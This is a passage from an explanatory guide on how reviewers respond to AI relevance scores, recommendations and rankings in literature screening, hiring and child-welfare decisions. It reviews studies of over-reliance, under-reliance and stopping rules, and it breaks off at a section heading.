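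These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many decisions GPT-4 reversed, assuming that a recommendation to fail never turned a fail into a pass. For proposals with subjective failures, recommendations alone reversed 20.3 / 76.3 = 27 per cent of the passes that screeners would otherwise have given, and recommendations with rationales reversed 42 per cent. For objective failures, the shares were 56 per cent without rationales and 48 per cent with them. Rationales made screeners almost as willing to defer to GPT-4 on matters of opinion as on matters of fact, but screeners still kept more than half of the passes that conflicted with a subjective recommendation.

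The difference is probably because a screener can check an objective claim in the application. If GPT-4 rejects a proposal because it has no prototype, she can look for one whether or not GPT-4 gives a rationale. She can't look up whether a proposal deserves a reviewer's time, so she may have only a plausible argument to weigh against her own impression. A literature review is probably closer to the objective case if its inclusion criteria are precise. Criteria such as "of interest to clinicians" leave more room for a rationale to persuade.

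The effects were similar for experts and community screeners, except that a pass recommendation with a rationale raised the pass rate by about 16 points among community screeners but only 3 among experts.

#### Whether the decisions improved

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes the assisted screeners as more discerning. They rejected more proposals, but they could have done that by copying a strict model. A separate group of MIT Solve judges provided a better test by rating the proposals on several measures of quality.

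Without AI, the proposals that screeners passed scored 0.26 points higher for feasibility than those they failed. The gap was 0.42 points with recommendations alone and 0.44 with rationales added. For innovativeness, the three gaps were 0.15, 0.37 and 0.31 points. Assisted screeners separated stronger proposals from weaker ones somewhat better. Lane and colleagues write that people with recommendations alone chose best, but the differences between the two assisted conditions are small relative to their uncertainty. The ratings don't show whether the additional influence of rationales improved screeners' choices.

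GPT-4's strictness also limits how far the experiment's results apply to relevance scores. In 37 per cent of unaided decisions, people passed a proposal that GPT-4 would have failed, and in only 9 per cent they failed one that it would have passed. Models that overrate relevance usually contradict people by favouring items they would reject. People may respond differently when the model is more lenient than they are.

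#### Looking more closely

The researchers recorded most screeners' mouse clicks to measure how closely they examined each proposal. They report that when GPT-4 failed a proposal on objective criteria and gave a rationale, screeners who examined the proposal more closely tended to override GPT-4 more often. They suggest that people who doubted the rationale searched the application for reasons to overrule GPT-4.

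This holds only in comparison with unaided screeners. Without AI, people who clicked more were much more likely to fail these proposals. With rationales, the link was in the same direction but only a little over a quarter as strong. The result is therefore weaker evidence of scrutiny than it first seems. Clicks also don't show whether a screener looked around because she already disagreed or came to disagree because of what she found. Decision times were about the same in all three conditions, although the countdown left little time for rereading.

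Rationales can help people reject a model's wrong answers. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered written logic questions with ChatGPT-5's help. Students who saw its explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones than students who saw only its answers. Explanations brought no clear benefit on the visual puzzles. The logic questions and their explanations were both in words, so students could compare them directly, as a reviewer can compare a rationale with an abstract.

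### Confidence after a contradiction

Even people who reject a score may feel less sure of their own answer. In August 2026, Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published an experiment on this with 440 people in *Decision Support Systems*. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes the procedure. After a short conversation, participants decided how much money to give another player, predicted how much that player had given them, and rated their confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as AI, which the researchers had set above or below their first prediction, and made a final prediction. The task did not involve relevance or a real model.

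Confidence fell after the advice, and it fell more among people who rejected it. The benchmark predicts much the same pattern, even though the people who accept advice are the ones admitting a mistake. If an 80 per cent accurate model disagrees with someone who is 90 per cent sure, she should keep her answer, but her confidence should drop 21 points, to 69 per cent. Someone who starts at 70 per cent should switch and drop only 7 points, to 63 per cent, and someone who starts at 60 per cent should switch and become more confident. The comparison is loose, because these participants predicted amounts of money rather than choosing between two answers. The estimates they saw were also invented and contained no real evidence about the other player, although participants couldn't have known that.

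Soleimanof and Neufeld also looked at how well each person's confidence matched the accuracy of their predictions. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48 per cent of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14 per cent of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly. This fits the pattern in Cohen and colleagues' puzzles and suggests that knowing when they are likely to be right affects how selectively people take advice.

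As in the news study, no group made the second judgement without advice, so the advice may not explain the whole fall in confidence. A University of Michigan study, however, found that disagreement from an AI did not significantly reduce people's confidence, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*. In the study, 482 US adults considered dilemmas such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then received an AI response that supported or challenged their reasoning. Support made them more confident. Those who were challenged were more likely to see the AI as machine-like and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

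The difference may come from the kind of question. The other player had given a specific amount of money, so an estimate that differed from a participant's own could mean she was wrong. The dilemmas had no correct answer, so participants could more easily dismiss a challenge as another opinion. Relevance judgements can resemble either kind of question, depending on how clearly the criteria define what counts as relevant.

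A loss of confidence can be useful if it changes what the reviewer does next. If she was 90 per cent sure that an abstract was irrelevant and a contradictory score rightly lowers that to 69 per cent, the abstract is still probably irrelevant. But the chance that she would be excluding a relevant paper has risen from 10 to 31 per cent, which is a good reason to ask a colleague to read it.

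## Following a wrong score

A reviewer does best to keep her answer when a wrong score contradicts it, but she doesn't know in advance which scores are wrong.

Suppose that the reviewer and a model each decide whether 100 abstracts belong in a review, and that an expert panel has settled the correct answers:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 58 | 12 | 70 |
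| Reviewer wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Working separately, the reviewer is right on 70 of 100 abstracts and the model on 80. Both are right on 58, only she is right on 12, and only the model is right on 22. If she accepts the model's answer in half of these 34 disagreements, with no sense of who is right, she adopts 6 of its 12 errors and 11 of its 22 correct answers. She keeps her other 6 correct answers, so she gets 58 + 6 + 11 = 75 right, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the model. If she always chose the right answer when they disagreed, she would get 58 + 12 + 22 = 92. She can't get the other 8 by choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong.

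| What she does when they disagree | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| never yields | 0 of 12 | 22 of 22 | 70 |
| yields half the time | 6 of 12 | 11 of 22 | 75 |
| always yields | 12 of 12 | 0 of 22 | 80 |
| yields mostly when the model is right | 3 of 12 | 4 of 22 | 85 |
| yields only when the model is right | 0 of 12 | 0 of 22 | 92 |

A reviewer who always follows the model's score over-relies on it as much as possible, yet she makes more correct choices than one who follows it half the time. Reporting only over-reliance would therefore make the better strategy look worse. The reviewer does better than the model only if her correct overrides outnumber her mistaken ones. In the fourth row, she makes 9 correct overrides and 4 mistaken ones, so she gets 85 choices right, compared with the model's 80.

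Many experiments do not record what people would have decided alone. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants accepted each figure or flagged it as incorrect, so they could err by accepting a wrong figure or flagging a right one. They were checking data rather than judging relevance. But a person who accepts a wrong figure might have made the same mistake without the AI. In the example above, the reviewer who yields half the time agrees with 14 of the model's 20 errors, or 70 per cent, although the scores caused only 6 of those 14 mistakes.

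### Abstract screening with AI appraisals

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a Utrecht University preprint, reports the experiments closest to the reviewer's own work. Participants decided whether to include abstracts in a realistic screening task. The researchers randomly assigned them to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. Every participant judged some abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, some with a less prestigious one and some with none. The researchers ran this design with Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals, 977 people in total.

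The AI either recommended an abstract or disapproved of it, without giving a graded relevance score. Participants were randomly assigned to see recommendations or disapprovals, so the verdicts seem to have come from the experiment's design rather than from a model's reading of each abstract. If so, a recommendation was right if the abstract happened to be relevant and wrong otherwise. An attentive participant might have become suspicious of an AI that recommended every abstract.

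In all three samples, the appraisals had a strong and consistent effect on decisions. Journal prestige mattered much less, and caused errors mainly by leading more people to wrongly include irrelevant abstracts that carried a prestigious journal's name. The preprint's abstract describes these effects but gives no error rates.

A study of screening has to report wrongly included and wrongly excluded abstracts separately, because the same amount of influence can do very different harm. Suppose that people working alone include 80 per cent of relevant abstracts and 20 per cent of irrelevant ones, and that a recommendation raises both figures by 15 points while a disapproval lowers both by 15. In a pool of 2,000 abstracts with 100 relevant ones, people who see only recommendations would include 95 relevant abstracts instead of 80, but also 665 irrelevant ones instead of 380. People who see only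 disapprovals would include just 95 irrelevant abstracts, but they would miss 35 relevant ones instead of 20. Their share of correct decisions would rise from 80 to 93.5 per cent, even though the review would be much worse.

People could also give an AI appraisal more weight than journal prestige without regarding AI as a greater authority. The appraisal directly addresses whether a paper fits the criteria, which is what participants have to decide, while a journal's name gives little indication of this. A condition in which the same appraisals came from a human colleague would help to separate the two explanations.

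Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers attributed each score to either a person or an AI. After the experts set their own mark, the researchers measured how far it was from an objective rating.

When the score was too harsh, experts' final marks were 22 per cent further from the proper mark if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. PsyPost reports that teachers left the harsh AI scores largely uncorrected. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Language models usually rate relevance too leniently, so the AI label may add little to the influence of a typical inflated score. It might do more harm in the rarer cases where a model scores a relevant abstract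 too low.

### Biased hiring recommendations

People can also follow a model whose errors show up only across many decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied this in hiring, where matching résumés to a job description is close to judging relevance. The 528 participants saw simulated recommendations. According to the University of Washington, simulation let the researchers control exactly how biased the recommendations were.

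In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés, and had to pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were men from one other group (Asian, Black or Hispanic), and the fifth was unqualified for the job. GPT-4o wrote the work histories. Forty other people had rated how qualified the candidates looked, and the researchers kept the four histories with the most similar ratings for each job. The researchers indicated race through names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association.

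Everyone completed one round without AI and then three rounds with it, in random order. The neutral AI recommended one white and one non-white candidate. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers used rates they had measured in three real language models, which favoured white candidates about 75 per cent of the time when ranking résumés. They also reversed those rates so that some participants saw an equally strong preference for non-white candidates.

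| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | People chose mostly white candidates, high-status jobs | People chose mostly white candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 49% | 41% |
| neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| moderate bias for white candidates | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| moderate bias for non-white candidates | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
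| severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

The percentages for people are estimates from a statistical model of 1,526 rounds. Participants completed 2,300 rounds, but the researchers dropped 345 in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and 429 more because of an error in the recommendation rates. Participants showed no significant preference for either group without AI or with neutral AI. When the AI was moderately biased, people's choices stayed within about six points of the AI's, although some did not differ significantly from choices made without AI or with neutral AI.

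#### What "up to 90%" means

According to the study's abstract, people favoured the AI's preferred group "up to 90% of the time". The 90 per cent is the share of rounds in which participants chose two of their three candidates from that group, not the share of all chosen candidates who came from it. Participants picked three people from two pairs of qualified candidates, so in every round that counted, they chose two from one group and one from the other.

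With severe bias towards white candidates for high-status jobs, the white share of all those chosen was therefore about

(0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 1) / 3 = 63 per cent

against about 50 per cent without AI. The design could not have produced a share above 67 per cent. A company that interviewed only one person per job could end up with a much more lopsided result if people followed its AI as closely.

People followed the severely biased AI around 90 per cent of the time, rather than nearly always, which the University of Washington interprets as a sign that awareness of bias helps only a little. The figures give this some support. If each participant either followed the AI or chose as they would have without it, then 81 per cent followed the severely biased AI for high-status jobs. Under moderate bias, choices moved slightly further than they would have if everyone had followed the AI. People seem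 to have held back somewhat when the bias was severe, though the estimates are too rough to say by how much.

It is less clear that participants over-relied on the AI in the sense of the 100-item table. The four candidates were equally qualified, so choosing any one of them was not a mistake in itself. Someone who can't tell which of two résumés is better in four minutes loses nothing by letting a recommendation break the tie. The result is a serious warning for employers, because near-ties are common in hiring and a small bias repeated over thousands of decisions becomes discrimination. But it doesn't show that people would follow an AI that recommended someone unfit for the job.

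#### People who thought poorly of the recommendations

After the experiment, participants rated how good the recommendations had been and how important to their decisions. People who thought them good or important tended to follow the bias more, but it also affected the others. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, severe bias towards non-white candidates lowered the estimated chance of choosing mostly white candidates for high-status jobs by 44.6 percentage points.

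Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, choices changed by only 4 points on average when the severely biased AI matched common stereotypes, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white ones for low-status jobs. Their choices changed by 49.3 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory. Participants also gave a single rating after seeing several kinds of recommendation, so some may have rated the AI as poor because they had noticed the severe bias, perhaps after following it in earlier rounds.

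The hiring data show little overall selective adherence, the tendency to follow a biased AI mainly when it agrees with one's own prejudices (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021, *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*). For high-status jobs, severe bias moved choices by 41 points towards white candidates or 40 points towards non-white candidates, depending on which group the AI favoured. Neither participants' stated beliefs nor a test of their unconscious associations between race and status helped to predict their choices.

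### Child-welfare workers and a faulty tool

Experienced staff at a child-welfare hotline did better at resisting wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines Allegheny County in the United States, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that used public records to predict two risks: that a child would later be placed outside the home, and that the child would become the subject of another report. The tool displayed the higher of the two risks as a score from 1 to 20, which is a forecast of risk rather than a judgement of relevance.

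If the predicted risk of placement was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered a fault that had fed the tool wrong data, often zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label. It would be unethical to deliberately give workers wrong scores about children at risk, so the fault offered a rare chance to see how they responded to wrong scores.

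The tool influenced which calls workers investigated, although they investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after its introduction. Among calls that the corrected calculation would label mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They were less likely to follow the label when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls that carried the label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They would have investigated many of the mislabelled families anyway, so the 57 per cent overstates how often the label misled them.

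Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. They were roughly as likely to investigate calls that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. For scores that were too high, a clear difference in investigation rates appeared only in the top range.

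A score was "wrong" in this study if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, but a correctly calculated score could still misjudge a family. Outcomes after the investigations give some independent support for the workers' choices. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

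The recalculated scores may still make the workers' judgment look slightly better than it was. They were based on later records, and a family's records can change as a case develops, for instance when staff identify a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. If a worker learned such a fact during the call, the recalculated score could match her decision partly because it used the same information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

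### What helped the call workers

The call workers differed from the hiring participants in several ways, and those differences were not randomly assigned. Access to other information probably mattered most. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family history that the tool had miscounted was still correct. They could therefore discover that a score was too low without knowing about the fault. Participants in the hiring experiment had four equally good résumés and no way to tell that a particular recommendation was wrong.

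A reviewer is somewhere between the participants who labelled news articles and the call workers. She can check the score against the abstract, which may plainly contradict it, but she has nothing else to check it against. The participants who labelled news articles had nothing else either, and they adopted GPT-4o's wrong labels about as readily as its right ones. Opening the full paper would make the reviewer's position more like that of the call workers.

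Expertise may also have helped. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. But expertise alone can't be enough, because the education experts left harsh AI scores largely uncorrected, and Lane and colleagues found that AI recommendations had similar effects on experts and non-experts at MIT Solve. Besides skill, an expert may need something to check the score against.

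The stakes were much higher on the hotline, where wrongly dismissing a report could leave a child in danger. The hiring participants received a flat payment of $8.65 for an imaginary decision. Higher stakes presumably make people look more carefully, but they don't reliably protect people who have no way of checking. Even with money at stake, participants who consulted a language model about films gave many more wrong answers than those who worked alone.

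How easily a person can reject a recommendation is a less convincing explanation. The hiring participants could ignore the AI without penalty but mostly followed it. Call workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores, yet they rejected about a third of them. They had a recognised reason to disagree, because the county treated the score as one consideration among others, such as what the caller had said and whether there had been a recent investigation.

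The tool also showed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, because workers could have noticed the zeros. But workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

### Rejecting accurate scores

In the 100-item example, the reviewer who never defers to the model adopts none of its errors but also misses all 22 of its corrections, and she has the worst result in the table.

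De-Arteaga and colleagues review research on both over-reliance and under-reliance. Automation bias means following a system despite available evidence that it is wrong. It includes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where they act on a false alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes. In earlier forecasting experiments, such as predicting how applicants would perform on an MBA course, some people preferred human judgement even after seeing evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Others knowingly gave up some accuracy for some control over the result. More recently, the ChatBench workers who used GPT-4o and the people who used the more accurate lie detector would also have done better if they had followed the model more often.

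The type of task may affect which error is more common. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where a person could in principle discover the truth, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do. Judging whether an abstract describes a trial on older adults is closer to diagnosis, while judging whether a candidate will do well in a job is forecasting, even if the software labels the result a relevance score. The division isn't strict, since the call workers were judging forecasts and neither ignored the tool nor followed it blindly.

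Whether people follow a wrong score also depends on the direction of the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly severe. The teachers who deferred to harsh AI scores did roughly the opposite, so people don't seem to generally prefer lenient or harsh errors.

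For the reviewer, the consequences of over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the score is high or low. She reads a paper she didn't need to if she follows a wrong high score, and misses a relevant study if she rejects a correct one. With low scores this is reversed, so following a wrong one means missing a relevant study, while rejecting a correct one only wastes time.

When a model overrates papers, the second of these errors becomes easier to make. A reviewer who finds that most papers with high scores are irrelevant has good reason to trust the scores less, but if she starts dismissing high-scoring papers without reading them, she will miss relevant ones that the model scored correctly.

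## What rankings and cut-offs keep people from seeing

Many screening tools sort abstracts by score, which affects a reviewer's choices before she judges anything. The order determines which abstracts she reads first, while she is fresh, and which she reaches late and may skim. If she stops at a cut-off, she never opens the abstracts past it, so she has no chance to disagree with their scores.

### Position and attention

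Most of the evidence on how a result's position affects whether people see it comes from web search, and much of it is old. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students mostly read from the top down. When they clicked on the first result, they had already looked at the second in 57 per cent of cases, the third in 30 per cent and the fifth in 9 per cent.

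The top results are usually the best ones, so clicks alone can't show whether people respond to position or quality. Researchers can separate the two by changing the order. In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) used an imitation of Google to show 30 science students some lists in the normal order and others in reverse. The result Google ranked first got 70 per cent of first clicks when it was at the top and 10 per cent when it was at the bottom. The result Google ranked tenth went from 2 per cent at the bottom to 41 per cent at the top. Another 14 students ranked a sample of the same results, shown in random order, and largely agreed with Google, so people could recognise the better results when they compared them.

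People may click on highly ranked results because they don't look any further, or because they look at several and trust the order. Joachims and colleagues found some evidence of trust. Their participants looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. In the study's second phase, some participants saw the normal order and others saw the top two results swapped. When independent judges considered the second result more relevant, participants who clicked on only one of the two chose the first 15 times and the second 9 times, but these clicks came from only 11 people.

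A much larger experiment suggests that position mainly affects what people look at. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used data on 166,036 hotel searches at the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers the hotels in random order. These customers clicked more on hotels near the top, but once they clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect whether they booked it. Under Expedia's normal ranking, position also seemed to affect bookings, because the hotels near the top suited customers better.

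*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski) repeated an eye-tracking experiment from *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues) in 2016 and found a similar division. Position had more influence than relevance on what the 25 students in Germany looked at, but relevance had more influence on what they clicked. When the list was reversed, they spent 38 seconds on the results page instead of 17, and about half of their first clicks still went to Google's best result at the bottom. Most of them studied library and information science, though, so they may have been unusually persistent. In the earlier *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007), people searched longer but succeeded less often when the result they needed was low on the page.

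A web searcher can stop at the first good page, but a literature reviewer usually needs every relevant study. If she has 3,000 abstracts and reads them all, a bad ranking can waste some of her attention, but she still sees every one. The ranking reduces how many she reads only if she stops early, so she needs a way to decide when to stop.

### Where to stop reading

One common rule is to stop screening after a long run of irrelevant records. *Smartphone- and Tablet-Based Tools to Assess Cognition* used a run of 100 and notes that other reviews have used runs of 20 to 500.

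A run of 100 irrelevant abstracts is weaker evidence that no relevant ones remain than it may seem to the person who has just read them. Suppose 1,000 abstracts remain, with ten relevant ones scattered among them at random. There is about a 35 per cent chance that the next 100 are all irrelevant. If the model has wrongly ranked those ten last, the next 100 are certain to be irrelevant.

Reviewers can also stop after a fixed time or a fixed share of the records, or read a random sample to estimate how many relevant records exist. *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* reports no consensus on which rule to use. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* compares 15 methods in simulations on 81 real data sets. Almost all either failed to stop safely or saved much less screening work than they could have. Only one reliably reached its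 target for recall, the share of relevant records that screening finds, and it did so by stopping late.

### Eligible studies near the bottom

Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested how far down a ranked list of abstracts a reviewer would have to read. They took 25 recent reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for exhaustive reviews of medical evidence, and repeated the original searches. GPT-5 ranked the abstracts for each review by how likely they were to qualify. Its prompt contained the review's criteria and one example of an included study. The researchers checked where GPT-5 had ranked the publications the Cochrane reviewers had included.

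The searches returned 144,120 abstracts, of which 1,123 belonged to included publications. Some of these publications were the main reports of a study's results, and others were supplementary, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. The researchers decided beforehand to call a tool highly useful if it ranked every eligible publication in the top 500 or the top 15 per cent.

| | Main reports | Supplementary publications |
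|---|---|---|
| Eligible publications | 535 | 588 |
| Share that GPT-5 put in the top 15% | 79% | 65% |
| Share of abstracts ranked above the lowest eligible one | 89% | 96% |

GPT-5 did far better than chance, which would have put only 15 per cent of eligible publications in the top 15 per cent, but a reviewer who stopped there would have missed 315 of the 1,123 eligible publications. The 89 and 96 per cent in the last row seem to describe the worst-placed publication in any of the 25 reviews, so the last eligible study in a typical review may have ranked much higher. But a reviewer can't know in advance whether hers is typical. Sung and colleagues also couldn't explain why some eligible studies ranked so low, which makes it hard to pick out the low-ranked abstracts that deserve a second look.

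They also tested ASReview, a specialised screening tool that updates its ranking as a person labels records. For ten of the reviews, they labelled up to 500 abstracts per review in the order ASReview presented them. They found 373 of 419 eligible publications, or 89 per cent, after reading at most 5,000 of 80,298 abstracts. Because they stopped at 500, we don't know whether the other 46 would have appeared soon afterwards or near the end.

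Sung and colleagues conclude that people must still read every abstract to find all eligible studies. This follows more from the strict goal than from poor rankings. They make an exception for scoping reviews, which map a field and don't need to include every study. Missing a protocol may also do little harm if the reviewer has the main report and can trace the protocol from it. The researchers acknowledge that a better prompt might have helped and expect later models to improve.

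### High recall with much less reading

Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, got much more encouraging results. They gave three language models the titles and abstracts from five reviews and asked for a decision on each record instead of a ranking. The instructions strongly favoured inclusion. A model could exclude a record only if the abstract clearly contradicted a criterion, and it had to assume that any missing information might be in the full text.

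The most successful model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, kept 179 of the 181 eligible studies and would have left people 824 of the 10,819 records to read, or about 8 per cent. Qwen 2.5 would have left even fewer, but it excluded 33 eligible studies. Overrating papers makes high scores less informative, but it is useful at this stage because a lenient model screens out fewer relevant papers.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gemini missed two of the 21 eligible studies in one review, so it failed in one review out of five if the standard is finding every eligible study. In another review it found all 18 eligible studies, but a model that misses 15 per cent on average would still do that about 5 per cent of the time. A rare, serious failure is also less likely to appear in five reviews than in 25. Looareesuwan and colleagues propose using the models to support a second human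 reviewer, not to run the whole selection process, so the first reviewer could still catch what a model missed.

### Rechecking a sample of exclusions

Reviewers who don't want to read everything can check some of the records that a model rejected. Martiadis, Scognamiglio and colleagues did this in *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* (September 2026), a review of brain-imaging studies. Claude, Anthropic's language model, sorted 687 records, proposing 24 for inclusion or full-text reading and 663 for exclusion. The reviewers examined all 24, rechecked a random 66 of the exclusions and agreed with every one.

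This result sounds close to proof that Claude made no mistakes, but a sample of 66 can easily miss a small number of errors. If 27 of the 663 exclusions were wrong, 636 were right. The chance of drawing 66 correct exclusions in a row is

636/663 × 635/662 × … × 571/598 = 5.6 per cent

With 28 wrong exclusions, it is 5.0 per cent. Smaller numbers of errors would go unnoticed more often:

| Wrong exclusions among the 663 | Chance that a sample of 66 contains none |
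|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 27 | 5.6% |
| 28 | 5.0% |

The clean sample is therefore good evidence that Claude wrongly excluded no more than about 27 records that deserved full-text reading, but it is little evidence about whether there were five such errors. It gives no reason to think that Claude made 27 errors, and on such a narrow topic there may well have been none. But the finished review contains only nine studies, so even one or two missing studies could matter. Of the 24 records that the reviewers read in full, 9 qualified. At that rate, 27 wrongly excluded records would have contained about ten eligible studies.

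A larger sample would help, but it would require much more reading. To get similar evidence against five or more errors, the reviewers would have had to recheck about 300 exclusions without finding a mistake. To rule out even a single error with 95 per cent confidence, they would have had to recheck 630 of the 663, so they would have saved almost no reading.

Martiadis and colleagues also write that two reviewers screened the titles and abstracts of all the records, which may mean that they read all 687. If so, Claude's screening kept no records from them, although its proposals could still have influenced their decisions. Martiadis and colleagues stress that the two reviewers made all final decisions, but if the reviewers read only the 24 proposals and the sample of 66, they approved the other 597 exclusions without reading them.

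### Passing, failing and reviewing at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, which had taken part in the experiment on GPT-4's recommendations and rationales, began regularly using an AI screening tool in 2025. MIT Solve received more than 2,900 applications that year, and its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* estimates that screening them manually would have taken over 190 hours. The tool halved the screening time.

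MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes how the tool gives each application a probability of passing the first round and uses two cut-offs to sort the applications into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only on those marked "To Review", so the cut-offs determine which applications staff have to read as well as which ones the tool rejects.

Staff rejected between 59 and 73 per cent of the applications they reviewed, depending on the subject of the competition, and only 3 per cent of those reviewed reached the semifinals. MIT Solve is considering whether to fail more of these applications automatically. Failing all of them would eliminate 30 semifinalists for every 1,000 applications. A modest change would probably eliminate fewer, since the applications that staff advanced had higher passing probabilities on average.

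Staff audited 80 of the automatic decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people failed, which later reviewers can still correct. The tool had failed the other two applications, and on review MIT Solve decided that it was right about one and wrong about the other, though the wrongly failed application was unlikely to have reached the semifinals.

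These are good results, but MIT Solve doesn't report how many of the 80 decisions were fails, so we can't tell what share of the fails were wrong. It also found that applications with higher passing probabilities tended to get better scores from reviewers in the next round. That comparison covers only applications the tool passed, because the ones it failed never reached those reviewers. Staff have to keep auditing the failed applications to learn about them.

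### Choosing news stories

A reporter has less need to find everything. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* (Hagar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding stories about how newsrooms use generative AI. Google Alerts collected articles, and OpenAI's language model o3 extracted possible leads and rated their newsworthiness from 1 to 5. Newsworthiness is broader than relevance, but o3 also judged how well each item met stated criteria.

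In one week, the system processed 89 articles and produced 274 leads. A reporter who covers the subject, and who was also one of the researchers, rated 20 of the leads, chosen at random. The average ratings were close, at 3.27 for the system and 3.47 for the reporter, but the two gave the same rating in only 27 per cent of cases and were within one point of each other in 47 per cent.

With a cut-off of 4 on o3's scores, the reporter also rated half of the leads above it highly, but half of all the leads the reporter rated highly fell below it. The researchers could find these missed leads only because the reporter had rated a random sample instead of the leads o3 scored highest.

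The reporter found the system useful for monitoring sources and removing obvious noise, and three of the leads that both the reporter and o3 rated highly were new to the reporter. It was less helpful for deciding what to write about. Among other errors, o3 overrated vague leads and underrated some with practical effects on newsrooms. The sample is tiny, and when three of the researchers rated 75 leads in an earlier test, their agreement was low, with kappas between 0.03 and 0.29. Another reporter might therefore have lost different stories below the same cut-off.

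With about 39 leads a day, a reporter could skim the whole list and use the ratings only to decide where to begin. But the list would still leave out any article that Google Alerts had missed, even one o3 would have rated highly.

### Overrides below the cut-off

Even perfect judgement can't make up for a cut-off that hides relevant items. In the earlier example with 2,000 abstracts, a reviewer who read only the high-scoring ones could override all 380 inflated scores but none of the ten that were too low, because she wouldn't see those ten abstracts.

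## When to show the score and what to show with it

When the reviewer opens an abstract, her screening tool can show the score before or after she forms a view, and can show it alone or with supporting material.

### Three arrangements

If the score comes first, the reviewer sees the model's score, say 80, then reads the abstract and confirms or changes the score. At two minutes each, 3,000 abstracts take her 100 hours, or less if she skims. Showing the score first helps most when it reflects something she would have missed. But she may also adopt a wrong score before forming her own view.

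If she judges first, as in the three-stage procedure, she writes down 40 before she sees the 80. In the earlier example with 100 abstracts, she and the model disagreed on 34. At that rate she would have about 1,020 abstracts to reread, which could add another 34 hours. But a wrong score can't influence her first reading, and she finds out exactly where she and the model differ. She may, however, stay too close to her own first answer.

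In selective review, the tool accepts the model's high-confidence decisions, and the reviewer judges only the uncertain cases. If reading every abstract would take her 100 hours and 60 per cent are uncertain, she reads for 60 hours. Her review prevents errors in the cases she reads, and she may read more carefully because there are fewer of them. But nobody catches the model's high-confidence errors.

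### The TREC 2024 comparison

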